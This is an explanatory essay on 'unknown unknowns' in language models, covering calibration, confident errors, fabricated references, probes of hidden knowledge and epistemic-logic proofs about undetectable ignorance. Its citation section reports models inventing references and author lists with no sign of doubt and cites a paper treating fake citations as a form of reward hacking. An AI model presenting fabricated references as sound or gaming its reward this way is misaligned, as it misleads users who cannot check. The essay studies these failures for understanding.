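# Unknown unknowns in language models: errors that neither the model nor its users can detect

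## What an unknown unknown is

An unknown unknown is something that a person or group does not know, or has wrong, without realising it. A known unknown is a gap they are aware of. For example, most people know that they don't know the population of Bolivia. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknown" famous at a press briefing in February 2002, though people in the American defence industry had been using it since the late 1960s. The idea is particularly relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them questions to which they don't know the answers themselves. A wrong answer may show no sign of doubt, and the reader may have no reason to object, so both the model and the reader can miss the error.

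### Knowledge, confidence and calibration

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To answer a question, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers set the network's internal numbers by training it to predict an enormous body of text, and then usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. The same process produces both true and false sentences, and no step in it looks anything up unless developers also connect the model to a search engine or a database.

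So what could it mean for such a program to know a fact? *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on the epistemology of language models, sets aside beliefs and mental states and treats an output as a claim that one can assess for its support. A system that outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" with no access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever goes on inside it. Experiments need something countable. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. Take a question, list some correct answers *a* and some wrong answers *b* of the same type, and form every pair. Given a score *S* that one can extract from the model for each answer, the degree of knowledge is

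$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

and K = 1 means full knowledge of that fact. The value depends on the score. The probability that the model will generate an answer is one possible score, and a reading taken from the network's internal activity is another, and the two can disagree about the same model and the same fact.

Researchers score a model against ground truth, the set of correct answers. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) first used an automatic marker that matched strings and looked for phrases of refusal. It was right only 68.8% of the time, and it failed to mark "not a real syndrome" as a correct reply to a question about an invented disease. They replaced it with a mixture of programmed checks and a second language model, which agreed with a human reader (one of the two authors) on 75 of 80 items.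 If the markers and the model under test all make the same mistake, the results count it as a correct answer.

Confidence is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely an answer is to be right. Users can compute it from the token probabilities, ask the model to state it in words, or repeat the question and see how often the same answer comes back. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. But calibration describes a set of answers and doesn't show which ones are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 95% confidence, fifty are wrong, and those fifty have the same confidence as the 950 correct ones. Calibration also tends to worsen when the inputs change. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, reproduces experiments on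 image classifiers in which calibration error grew as the images became more corrupted, under every uncertainty estimation method tested.

The popular word for false output is hallucination. Valdenegro-Toro uses it for what a model produces when asked about things outside its knowledge, such as citations to literature that does not exist. Hallucinations and unknown unknowns overlap only partly, because users spot some hallucinations at once. A wrong date that a model reproduces from a bad textbook may well be an unknown unknown, though few people would call it a hallucination.

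### The four-way table

Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns in reply to a journalist who had mentioned reports of no direct link between Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he says he first heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats. Some intelligence briefers there treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. People can make the same mistake with a language model if they assume there is no reason to doubt an answer because the model expresses no doubt.

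Pairing "known" and "unknown" in every combination gives a table with four cells: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. The examples come from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which applied the table to language models.

| | One has the knowledge | One lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **One realises it** | Known known: the boiling temperature of water | Known unknown: how many planets there are in the universe |
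| **One does not realise it** | Unknown known: how to tell the stomach to digest | Unknown unknown: how gravity works, before anyone had discovered it |

Amayuelas and colleagues studied only the known unknowns. They had crowd workers write 3,437 questions to which nobody has a definite answer, such as which stock will do best over the next ten years, and tested whether models expressed uncertainty about them. A model that does well on this test can recognise questions that people already regard as open, but the test doesn't cover questions that people wrongly think they have settled.

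The table doesn't specify whose knowledge and whose awareness it describes, and the model, its designer and its user are all candidates. The unknown knowns, which Rumsfeld left out, have been interpreted in different ways. Amayuelas and colleagues use the cell for what a person's body can do without the person's attention. Valdenegro-Toro uses it for abilities that a type of neural network had all along but its designers had not noticed, so the network has the knowledge and the designers lack the awareness.

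Writers also disagree about whether mistaken beliefs count as unknown unknowns. The philosopher Ann Kerwin, in *None too solid*, a 1993 paper on medical ignorance, listed the things we do not know we do not know separately from the things we think we know but do not. The psychologist Michael Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, counts both as unknown unknowns and calls the mistaken beliefs "false convictions". Smithson's usage seems better for language models. A person with the wrong date for a battle lacks the right date and does not realise it, which is what the bottom right cell describes. But Kerwin's distinction is still needed within that cell because the remedies differ. Anyone can test a false conviction by looking it up, but people cannot look up something they have never thought of.

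### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no usable sign of doubt. It becomes a joint unknown unknown, shared by the model and the user, when no available signal from the model distinguishes it from true answers and the user accepts it after ordinary checks.

The definition depends heavily on the word "available", which Mason and Anand make precise with an observation model. This is a function that takes everything going on inside a system (retrieved documents, probabilities, intermediate computations) and returns the part an overseer can see. In a chat window, that part is only the text. A programmer may also get the token probabilities. Mason and Anand tested four small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 questions, half of which had no true answer. They measured the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability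 over many possible next tokens. Entropy separated sound answers from fabrications with an AUC of 0.757. (The AUC is the chance that a random bad answer scores as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When they asked the models to state their own confidence, the AUC was only between 0.28 and 0.36, with the highest confidence on plausible fabrications. Someone who knew that the score was consistently backwards could reverse it, but a user who takes it at face value is worse off than with no signal at all.

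The same false answer can therefore be a joint unknown unknown for a person using a chat window and a flagged error for an engineer who can see the model's probabilities. With an AUC of 0.757, though, many fabrications still look as safe as true answers, and these remain joint unknown unknowns even for the engineer.

Repeating the question is the other obvious way to look for a signal. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, worked out what repetition can and cannot reveal. They reworded each question 20 ways, collected 100 answers, and ran a series of statistical tests. If most of the answers are invalid, or if they look like uniform guessing, the model's knowledge is absent. If two or more answers stand out from the rest, it is conflicting. If a single one does, it is consistent. Conflicting and consistent knowledge each divide into correct and wrong, which makes five statuses in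 all, and "consistent wrong" is the model's side of a confident error. Every test up to that final division uses only the model's own answers. Dividing consistent correct from consistent wrong takes the ground truth, because in all other respects the two look alike. Across nine models and four sets of questions, consistent knowledge, right or wrong, was more common than conflicting knowledge. Repetition thus exposes the errors on which a model wavers and passes over the settled ones. (All the questions had three answer options; free-form answers have more room to vary.)

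"Ordinary checks" should mean the checks users actually make, which fall well short of what a conscientious person would do. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 researchers about references. Among respondents who were authors, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries unchecked, and 76.7% of the reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The survey was small, but the same team also examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 and found invalid ones in 604 papers, all of which had got past authors and reviewers. Human carelessness accounts for some of them, since the share of papers with an invalid citation already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, before rising to 1.61% in 2025. A definition that required conscientious checks would exclude most of these errors, even though they reached the published literature.

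### Missing questions

The other kind of unknown unknown is a relevant question that neither the model nor the user would think to raise. It can occur even when every statement in the exchange is true. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot for the usual dose of a new medicine and gets the correct figure. The patient also takes another medicine that makes the new one dangerous, but neither the patient nor the chatbot brings it up.

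Smithson gives unforeseen drug interactions as an example of this type and points out that research practice produces them, because testing a drug alone cannot show how it behaves alongside others. In *A mixed methods study on medicines information needs and challenges*, family doctors in New Zealand could easily name their known unknowns, such as how to advise a pregnant patient about antidepressants when no firm guideline exists. But one of them said, "My big issue really comes back to knowing what I don't know."

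The parts of a drug interaction are at least familiar. Both drugs have names, and a pharmacist with a list of a thousand drugs could in principle check all 499,500 pairs. A harder case is unawareness, which means lacking the concept itself. If nobody has the concept, there is no list to check. KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns*, a magazine column, argues that Rumsfeld's own example was too easy, since the idea of a foreign country supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction fits what people already understand. The column's examples are Newton's gravity and Impressionist painting, which changed the terms in which people thought.

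In an image classifier, the two kinds of unknown unknown are hard to tell apart. A network that has learned only cats and dogs must label a fox as one or the other, so a missing category shows up as a wrong label. Machine-learning researchers first borrowed the phrase mostly for such mislabellings. A language model doesn't have to choose from a fixed set of labels, and it can answer a question well when neither it nor the user has thought to ask the question that mattered.

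The definition is hard to apply. Every conversation leaves countless questions unasked, nearly all of them rightly, so "bears on the matter" has to be limited to the few that would have changed what the person did. A confident error can be checked against the correct answer, but there is no list of missing questions to check against unless someone better informed writes one.

### Unknown to whom, and when

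That better-informed person is part of the concept. Smithson argues that any proper discussion of ignorance must track who attributes it to whom. An unknown unknown involves three roles. The possessor has the gap, the unknower does not know that the gap is there, and the claimant makes the statement about it. People who overlook a gap of their own are both possessor and unknower. *The Pragmatics and the Normativity of Ignorance Attributions*, a philosophical paper, discusses the sentence "In the Seventies most people were ignorant of the fact that smoking kills you." The claimant is a later speaker. A smoker of the 1970s who never suspected the danger was both possessor and unknower, and anyone who had followed the medical evidence could have pointed out the gap at the time. A problem arises when the claimant and the unknower are the same person at the same moment, because I cannot name a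 fact and truthfully add that it has never crossed my mind. Logicians have turned this difficulty into proofs.

The unknown unknowns reported in language models are usually errors that both the model and its user missed and that a researcher found with an answer key. Even a large collection of such examples therefore contains only errors that someone caught, and there is no reason to suppose that uncaught errors resemble the caught ones.

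Whether an error counts as an unknown unknown depends on the methods available for detecting it as well as on the people involved. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a reference as fabricated when its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. They acknowledge that this would include a real paper missing from all four. Checking a fifth index might move some references out of the fabricated category without any change in the models. A reader with no index cannot tell fabricated references from real ones.

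Dates matter for a similar reason. In *Conceptualising and Teaching Biomedical Uncertainty to Medical Students*, the clinician R. K. McKinley recalls treatments that were once considered little short of attempted murder but became best practice within half a career. A doctor who condemned one of them early on may have been making an error that no colleague or textbook of the day could have corrected, and that can be recognised as an error only in hindsight.

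### Five cases

If a model invents a citation but its wording or the probabilities shown on screen indicate doubt, the error is a known unknown rather than an unknown unknown. The user has a warning and can easily act on it.

Invented citations often lack the warning, however. In the models that Mason and Anand tested, entropy ran backwards on citations: the invented ones came with lower entropy than the real ones. Their explanation is that a model can fluently continue the standard format of a reference, whereas a real one calls for specific details that the training text contained only rarely. A filter for low certainty would have flagged the true references. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes, a fabricated citation looks exactly as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check it. So everything hangs on the check. Topaz and colleagues asked 26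 models, without web search, to supply references missing from 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated; for the five models released in 2026 the figure was 35.3%. A title search exposes all of these. (Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided the problem by declining 52.1% of the time, on the ground that it could not supply reliable details.)

Searching for a cited paper can miss errors in its author list. In 7,581 responses, the model named a real paper with a working identifier, but the author list was correct in only 51.7% of the responses where it could be scored. The incorrect lists typically had a genuine first author followed by invented coauthors. A user who searches for the title and stops after finding the paper has made an ordinary check and still accepted a false author list. If the model gave no hint of doubt, the error counts as an unknown unknown.

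Suppose a model dates the signing of the Treaty of Nanking to 1843 instead of 1842, with high probability however the question is worded. The user vaguely remembers 1843 from school, glances at a web page, sees 1843 there (the year in which Britain and China exchanged ratifications) and moves on. This case meets all the conditions and is the clearest joint confident error of the five. The user's agreement adds very little evidence, because the user's memory and the model's training text may both derive from the same mistaken books. The error is an unknown unknown for this model and user, even though a historian of China would correct it immediately.

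A doctor treating an infected wound in 1850 does not ask which antibiotic to use. The doctor has no beliefs about antibiotics, true or false, and could accurately say "I have no drug that will cure this." This is a missing question, or more exactly, unawareness. If the doctor had also declared that no drug could ever cure such a wound, that would have been a confident error as well. Nobody in 1850 knew about antibiotics, so only someone later can describe the gap. The gravity example from Amayuelas and colleagues is similar but a little less clean, because people before Newton knew that stones fall and could ask why. They could not ask how strongly two distant bodies attract each other.

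A model can encode a fact but fail to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, and it belongs in the unknown known cell. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is correct. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers on the list with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs to rank. The generation probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all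 eight correctly.

Over all the questions, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities, from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's attempts had produced the right answer.

This case is not an unknown unknown for the model alone, because the information is in the model. It quite possibly is one for the model and a person at a chat window together, because the person reads "BMW", sees no doubt and learns nothing from a probe that somebody else could have run. The probe's help is also limited. When the model never generated the right answer, the researchers had to add it to the list, so somebody already had to know it. Without that help, a probe might still give the wrong answer a low score, as it did here with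 0.024 for "BMW", and so turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown. As Gekhman and colleagues note, recognising that an answer is wrong is not the same as knowing the right answer.

An error can be an unknown unknown even if an absent expert would see it at once. Suppose a model recommends the wrong form of contract and a shopkeeper signs it, though any commercial lawyer would have spotted the mistake. The error is an unknown unknown for the model and the shopkeeper, but would not be if the lawyer were in the room. It counts even though a phone call would have settled the matter, because the shopkeeper had no reason to make the call. Smithson advises keeping company with people whose knowledge differs from one's own, and adds that most of us instead choose friends who share our blind spots. Nearly every error that a study can measure is also of this kind, with the researcher as the expert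 who finds it later.

### Errors that nobody could ever detect

In all five cases, somebody has the missing knowledge or will eventually have it. On a stricter reading, an "unknown unknown" is an error that nobody could ever discover by any method.

On the strict reading, an unknown unknown must be an error that is both undetectable and unsuspected. Being unknowable is not enough. Smithson remarks that people may believe they cannot know when or how they will die until it happens, and this is still a known unknown because they are aware of the question.

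The natural objection is that an error has no effects if it leaves no trace, so there is no reason to care about it. If the error changed anything, such as who recovered or which bridge fell, that change would be a trace that an investigator could in principle find.

An error can still cause harm that nobody traces back to it. Imagine that a model recommends a dose that is slightly too high, doctors adopt it, and the rate of a complication rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. A doctor with 200 patients would see eleven cases on average instead of ten, and would not notice the difference. Nobody could identify which of the eleven was the extra case. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 31,000 patients at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and nobody runs a trial that large without a reason to doubt the dose. Across 200,000 patients, the error would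 cause the complication in a thousand more people.

A defender of the objection can fairly answer that this error is detectable, since the large trial is possible even if it never happens. The example still refutes the looser and more common view that unnoticed errors do no damage. Answering the strict version requires extending the example so that the patients die, the records burn, the drug goes out of use, and a century later no possible inquiry could recover what the dose did. The harm would be just as real. The objection confuses having an effect with leaving lasting evidence of it. It is right in a narrower sense, because nobody can ever exhibit such an error. No experiment can therefore count these errors, and any claim about how many a model makes would have to rest on something other than examples.

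## Why nobody can point to their own unknown unknowns

Nobody can name one of their own unknown unknowns, because they would have to notice it first. Logicians have proved versions of this claim for errors a person is confident about and for concepts a person lacks. The same limit applies to a model and a user who share everything they know, but not to an outsider.

### Kit Fine's proof

In *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Kit Fine proved that nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance, which means being ignorant whether one is ignorant about something. Write $Kp$ for "one knows that $p$", $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and". (This $K$ has nothing to do with the fraction in the previous section.) The proof uses three kinds of ignorance:

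- One is ignorant whether $p$ if one knows neither $p$ nor its opposite: $Ip = \neg Kp \wedge \neg K\neg p$.
- One has second-order ignorance if one is ignorant whether one is ignorant: $IIp = \neg KIp \wedge \neg K\neg Ip$.
- One has unknown ignorance if one is ignorant and doesn't know it: $Ip \wedge \neg KIp$. Fine calls this "Rumsfeld ignorance".

A confident error is a case of unknown ignorance. Someone who is sure that Britain and China signed the Treaty of Nanking in 1843 doesn't know that the year was 1843, because it was 1842, and doesn't know that it wasn't 1843. This person is therefore ignorant of whether the year was 1843, and unaware of that ignorance.

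Fine assumes that whatever one knows is true ($Kp \to p$) and that whenever one knows something, one knows that one knows it ($Kp \to KKp$, which logicians call positive introspection). He also makes the background assumption that one knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what one knows. Together, these three assumptions make up a system called S4, in which the proof has four steps.

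1. *Second-order ignorance implies ignorance.* Suppose one is not ignorant whether $p$. Then one knows $p$ or knows $\neg p$. If one knows $p$, positive introspection gives $KKp$. Nobody who knows $p$ is ignorant whether $p$, so one can infer that one isn't ignorant, which gives $K\neg Ip$. In that case one has no second-order ignorance. The same reasoning works for $\neg p$.
2. *Second-order ignorance implies unknown ignorance.* Step 1 supplies $Ip$, and the definition of $IIp$ already contains $\neg KIp$.
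3. *Nobody can know of their own unknown ignorance.* Suppose $K(Ip \wedge \neg KIp)$. Anyone who knows both halves knows the first, so $KIp$. But whatever one knows is true, so the second half is true, and it is $\neg KIp$. This is a contradiction.
4. *Nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance.* Anyone who knew $IIp$ could infer unknown ignorance by step 2, and would then know what step 3 rules out.

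Only three possibilities remain for any $p$. A person isn't ignorant about $p$, is ignorant and knows it, or is ignorant at every level. In the last case, they don't know whether they are ignorant, don't know whether they are ignorant of that, and so on. Fine compares this condition to a black hole.

Fine argues that a person with second-order ignorance cannot discover it by listing everything they know and looking for what is missing, because they could never know that the list was complete. If they knew that, they would see that neither $p$ nor $\neg p$ was on it and so learn of their ignorance.

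Step 3 would work for any statement of the form "$q$, and one does not know that $q$". Frederic Fitch published the general result in 1963. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) shows for several logics that every unknowable statement is equivalent to one of this form. If nobody can know a statement, then it is unknown whenever it is true, so adding "and one does not know it" does not change when it is true. The obstacle therefore comes from the statement's form, not from facts about treaties or dates, which anyone can look up.

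*We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a reply to Fine, argues that people can justifiably assert their second-order ignorance even though they can't know they have it. In its logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, whether or not anyone knows the proof. But a proof that neither the model nor the user has found won't help them locate an error.

### Knowing that one knows

Philosophers dispute positive introspection, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, it holds for a strong concept of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence, but the logician Jaakko Hintikka acknowledged that the standards for such knowledge seem unrealistically high. The principle has plausible counterexamples under a more ordinary concept of knowledge. For example, a pupil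 who learned the date of a battle, and writes it down correctly while convinced she is guessing, arguably knows the date without knowing that she knows it.

Positive introspection is even less plausible for language models. Under the definition Gekhman and colleagues use, a model knows a fact if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Positive introspection would require a model that correctly ranks the possible makers of a bus to also correctly rank the answers to "Do you know who makes this bus?" The answers to that second question have their own scores, and nothing in the definition or the training guarantees that a model that ranks the first set correctly will also rank the second correctly. How well models do on such questions has to be tested, so positive introspection can't be assumed as an axiom.

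Step 1 fails without positive introspection, because the pupil can know the date without knowing whether she is ignorant of it. Fine shows that in the weaker system T, any pattern of ignorance at the different levels is consistent, and someone can know of their own second-order ignorance without contradiction. So Fine's main theorem doesn't apply to a language model, and perhaps not to people either.

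Step 3 still holds, because it needs only the principles that whatever is known is true and that anyone who knows two things together knows each of them. Unknown ignorance is also much closer to what people mean by an unknown unknown. The pupil, by contrast, knows the date and is mistaken only about her own abilities.

A language model might violate even the principle that knowing two things together means knowing each of them, because it could give a high score to a whole sentence and a low score to its first half. It could then generate "I don't know who makes this bus, and I don't realise that I don't know" and count as knowing the whole sentence without knowing the first half. But a user who read and believed the sentence would learn from it that the model doesn't know who makes the bus.

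*Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025) allows one standard for whether a person knows something and another for whether they know that they don't know it. This is useful when a model's output and internal activity disagree, because one might test for ignorance with the model's answers and for awareness of that ignorance with a probe of its internal activity. Step 3 still applies to any single standard: if the probe's readings define what is known, they can't reveal something that is unknown by that standard. But the probe can, without contradiction, reveal an error that the answers give no sign of.

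### A model and a user who pool what they know

The model and the user can't find their unknown unknowns by putting their knowledge together. We can see why by picturing knowledge as a set of possible worlds. Someone knows $p$ if $p$ is true in every world that their knowledge leaves open. The truth assumption means that the world they are in is always among the open ones, which makes the relation "leaves open" reflexive. Positive introspection means that the relation is transitive, so if world $w$ leaves $v$ open and $v$ leaves $x$ open, then $w$ leaves $x$ open.

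Two people who pool their knowledge can rule out any world that either could rule out alone. The remaining worlds are those that both leave open, given by the intersection of their two relations. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a paper about networks of processors, treats the result as the knowledge of a single agent who has the whole group's view. This is usually called distributed knowledge, and *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) defines it the same way.

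The intersection of two reflexive and transitive relations is also reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive because each partner leaves the actual world open. It is transitive because if both partners leave $v$ open from $w$ and $x$ open from $v$, then each leaves $x$ open from $w$. Pooled knowledge therefore obeys the same axioms as one person's, and Fine's proof still works when "the pair knows" replaces "one knows". Even if positive introspection fails for either partner, the pair can't avoid step 3.

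The treaty example can be modeled with two possible worlds. In the actual world, $w$, Britain and China signed in 1842. In world $v$ they signed in 1843, and the model and the user both know this from reliable sources, so they can rule out $w$. In $w$ they can't rule out either world, because neither of them can tell a false memory of 1843 from a true one. They therefore don't know in $w$ whether the date was 1843. They also don't know that they are ignorant of this, because for all they know they are in $v$, where they would know the date. Combining what they know doesn't help, because neither can rule out a world that the other can't.

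A historian who has read the treaty can rule out $v$. In $w$, she knows that the pair is ignorant of the date and unaware of its ignorance. This isn't a contradiction because the knower and the ignorant party are different, whereas step 3 needed them to be the same. If the historian joins the conversation and shares what she knows, the enlarged group knows the date and the unknown unknown disappears. Pooling knowledge therefore helps when members rule out different worlds, but it can't show a group its own remaining errors.

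*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) compares a group's pooled knowledge with what the group could learn if its members told each other everything they could. Anything the group could learn this way is also pooled knowledge, so real conversations can do no better than pooling. Some pooled knowledge can't be learned even through full communication.

### Concepts that one lacks

Fine's proof is about statements that a person could consider, but the doctor of 1850 in the previous section couldn't consider any statement about antibiotics. Economists became interested in cases like this because contracts can't provide for events that nobody foresaw. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use the example of someone who orders a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway, as happened to the economist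 Oliver Hart. They point out that it would be absurd to say that this person knows that he doesn't know about the regulations.

The standard model has a set $\Omega$ of possible states, and an event is any set of states. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows that event $E$ has occurred, $U(E)$ is the set in which the agent is unaware of $E$, and $\neg E$ is everything outside $E$. The theorem uses four conditions, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field, sets out as follows:

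- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K\neg K(E)$.
- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. $KU(E) = \varnothing$.
- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of it. $U(E) \subseteq UU(E)$.
- *Necessitation*: the agent always knows the trivial event that some state or other obtains. $K(\Omega) = \Omega$.

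The proof takes one line:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing$$

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event $U(E)$. By KU introspection, the agent knows $U(E)$ in no state, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is the whole of $\Omega$. By necessitation, the agent knows $\Omega$ in every state, so $U(E)$ is empty. An agent who meets all four conditions is therefore aware of every event.

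Giving up necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with the weaker condition that an agent who is aware of something knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". They proved that an agent who is unaware of even one thing would then be unaware of everything and know nothing.

A story about Sherlock Holmes shows the problem. A dog barks if a human intrudes (state $a$), a cat howls if a dog intrudes (state $b$), and the night is silent if nobody comes (state $c$). Watson understands the noises but infers nothing from the silence, so in $c$ he still thinks all three states are possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But this happens only in $c$, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as the event "nobody came". Watson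 is aware of the possibility that nobody came, so the model also makes him aware of his own unawareness, which he was supposed to overlook.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of each state in these models as both the economist's description of how things might be and the agent's own. But an unaware agent's descriptions ought to leave something out.

### The owner and the buyer

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, solved the problem by using several state spaces instead of one. They arranged the spaces in a lattice, ordered from richer to poorer vocabularies. Every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each poorer one that leaves out some of the details.

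Their example has an owner and a potential buyer of a firm. In Schipper's version, a share is worth 100 dollars. Only the owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the share's value by 20 dollars, and only the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by 20 dollars. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen.

The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Two smaller spaces sit below it, each with two states. One mentions only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The bottom space has a single state that mentions neither. Whichever of the four states is true, the owner considers the two states in the lawsuit-only space, and the buyer considers the two in the innovation-only space. The lawsuit is a known unknown for the owner, while the innovation is an unknown unknown because it doesn't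 appear in any state the owner considers.

Suppose the buyer offers 100 dollars a share. The buyer thinks a share is worth 100 or 120 dollars and the owner thinks 80 or 100, so both want to trade. The owner knows that the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, and so assumes that the buyer values a share at exactly 100 dollars. The buyer reasons the same way about the owner and the innovation. Each can therefore name what the other has overlooked, but not what they have overlooked themselves. Heifetz and colleagues show that standard models in which agents know only truths rule out such a trade, in which both sides strictly want to trade and their willingness is common knowledge.

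The lattice also blocks the one-line proof. The negation of an event now covers only the states whose vocabulary can express the event, so $\neg K(U(E))$ consists of all states that can express $E$, rather than all states. An unaware agent doesn't know even this trivial event, because the states she considers can't express it. The chain now ends in $U(E)$ instead of the empty set, so it proves only the tautology that the agent is unaware of $E$ whenever she is unaware of $E$.

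Another repair, by the economist Jing Li, builds the state space from yes-or-no questions, so it comes closest to the idea of a missing question. As Schipper explains, the questions "Will there be a lawsuit?" and "Will there be an innovation?" have four possible pairs of answers, and each pair is one state in the full space. An agent with only one of the questions in mind has a space of two states, and an agent with neither has a space of one.

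The owner and the buyer can easily pool their lists of questions. But suppose the firm's main patent is invalid and neither has thought to ask about it. The combined list doesn't contain this question either, so it is missing for the pair. A conversation may prompt somebody to think of it, but then it is no longer missing. Schipper notices a similar difficulty with an earlier model by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern: showing the model to the buyer would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit.

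### Objections to the 1998 theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it rules out unawareness in a single state space. Some states in a model represent situations the economist wants to describe, while others only represent what the agent thinks possible. For example, a model of rational people who doubt each other's rationality includes states in which those people are irrational, though the economist doesn't predict that anyone will be. The arguments for the conditions on unawareness support them only in the states the economist wants to describe, but the proof applies them in every state.

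Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states. In the state that represents the actual situation, all the conditions hold and the agent is unaware of an event. KU introspection fails in one of the other two. They also give a reason to expect such failures. The conditions imply that an unaware agent doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness. To represent that someone doesn't know something, a model usually includes a state in which it is false. Here that is a state in which she does know of her unawareness, so KU introspection fails there.

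This is a good objection to the 1998 proof, but Fritz and Lederman go on to prove a new theorem that avoids it. The theorem assumes, for a single state, that anyone aware of "not $p$" is aware of $p$, and that anyone aware of "$p$ and $q$" is aware of both $p$ and $q$. If an agent is aware of some event $E$, she is also aware of $\Omega$, because $E$ is the same set of states as "$E$ and $\Omega$". She is then aware of the negation of $\Omega$, which is the empty event. For any event $F$, the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and $F$", so she is aware of every event.

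Fritz and Lederman reply that the assumption about "and" fails for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. Inspector Gregory, in the Holmes story, had the concepts he needed to think about a silent dog but didn't attend to it. Having the concepts is what matters for unawareness in the sense used here, and for that kind of awareness the assumption seems right, because nobody can conceive of "the firm is profitable and faces a lawsuit" without the concept of a lawsuit. The single state space fails here because it can't distinguish "the firm is profitable" from "the firm is profitable, and it either faces a lawsuit or does not". The two are true in the same states, but only the second requires the concept of a lawsuit.

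Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects to necessitation instead. An unaware agent violates negative introspection, the principle that whenever one doesn't know something, one knows that one doesn't. Because negative introspection implies necessitation, Rathke concludes that an unaware agent must violate necessitation too, and that Dekel and colleagues were therefore wrong to assume it. This doesn't follow, because a principle can fail while something it implies remains true. Watson, for example, violates negative introspection in state $c$ but satisfies necessitation, since he knows in every state that one of the three states obtains.

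Rathke also proposes a revised knowledge operator, which removes from $K(E)$ the states in which the agent is unaware of $E$. When the event is $\Omega$, it removes every state in which the agent is unaware of anything. In state $c$, Watson knew only the event $\Omega$, so under the revised operator he knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues had already dismissed this sort of unawareness as trivial.

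### Can one know that one doesn't know everything?

The later paper *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) makes a more general claim. It assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, and that if $E$ implies $F$, knowing $E$ implies knowing $F$. The main theorem is $K\neg K\Omega = \varnothing$, which means that the agent never knows that it does not know $\Omega$. Because whatever the agent knows is true, $K\neg K\Omega$ lies inside $\neg K\Omega$. Because $\neg K\Omega$ is part of $\Omega$, the second assumption implies that $K\neg K\Omega$ also lies inside $K\Omega$. These two sets are complements, so $K\neg K\Omega$ is empty.

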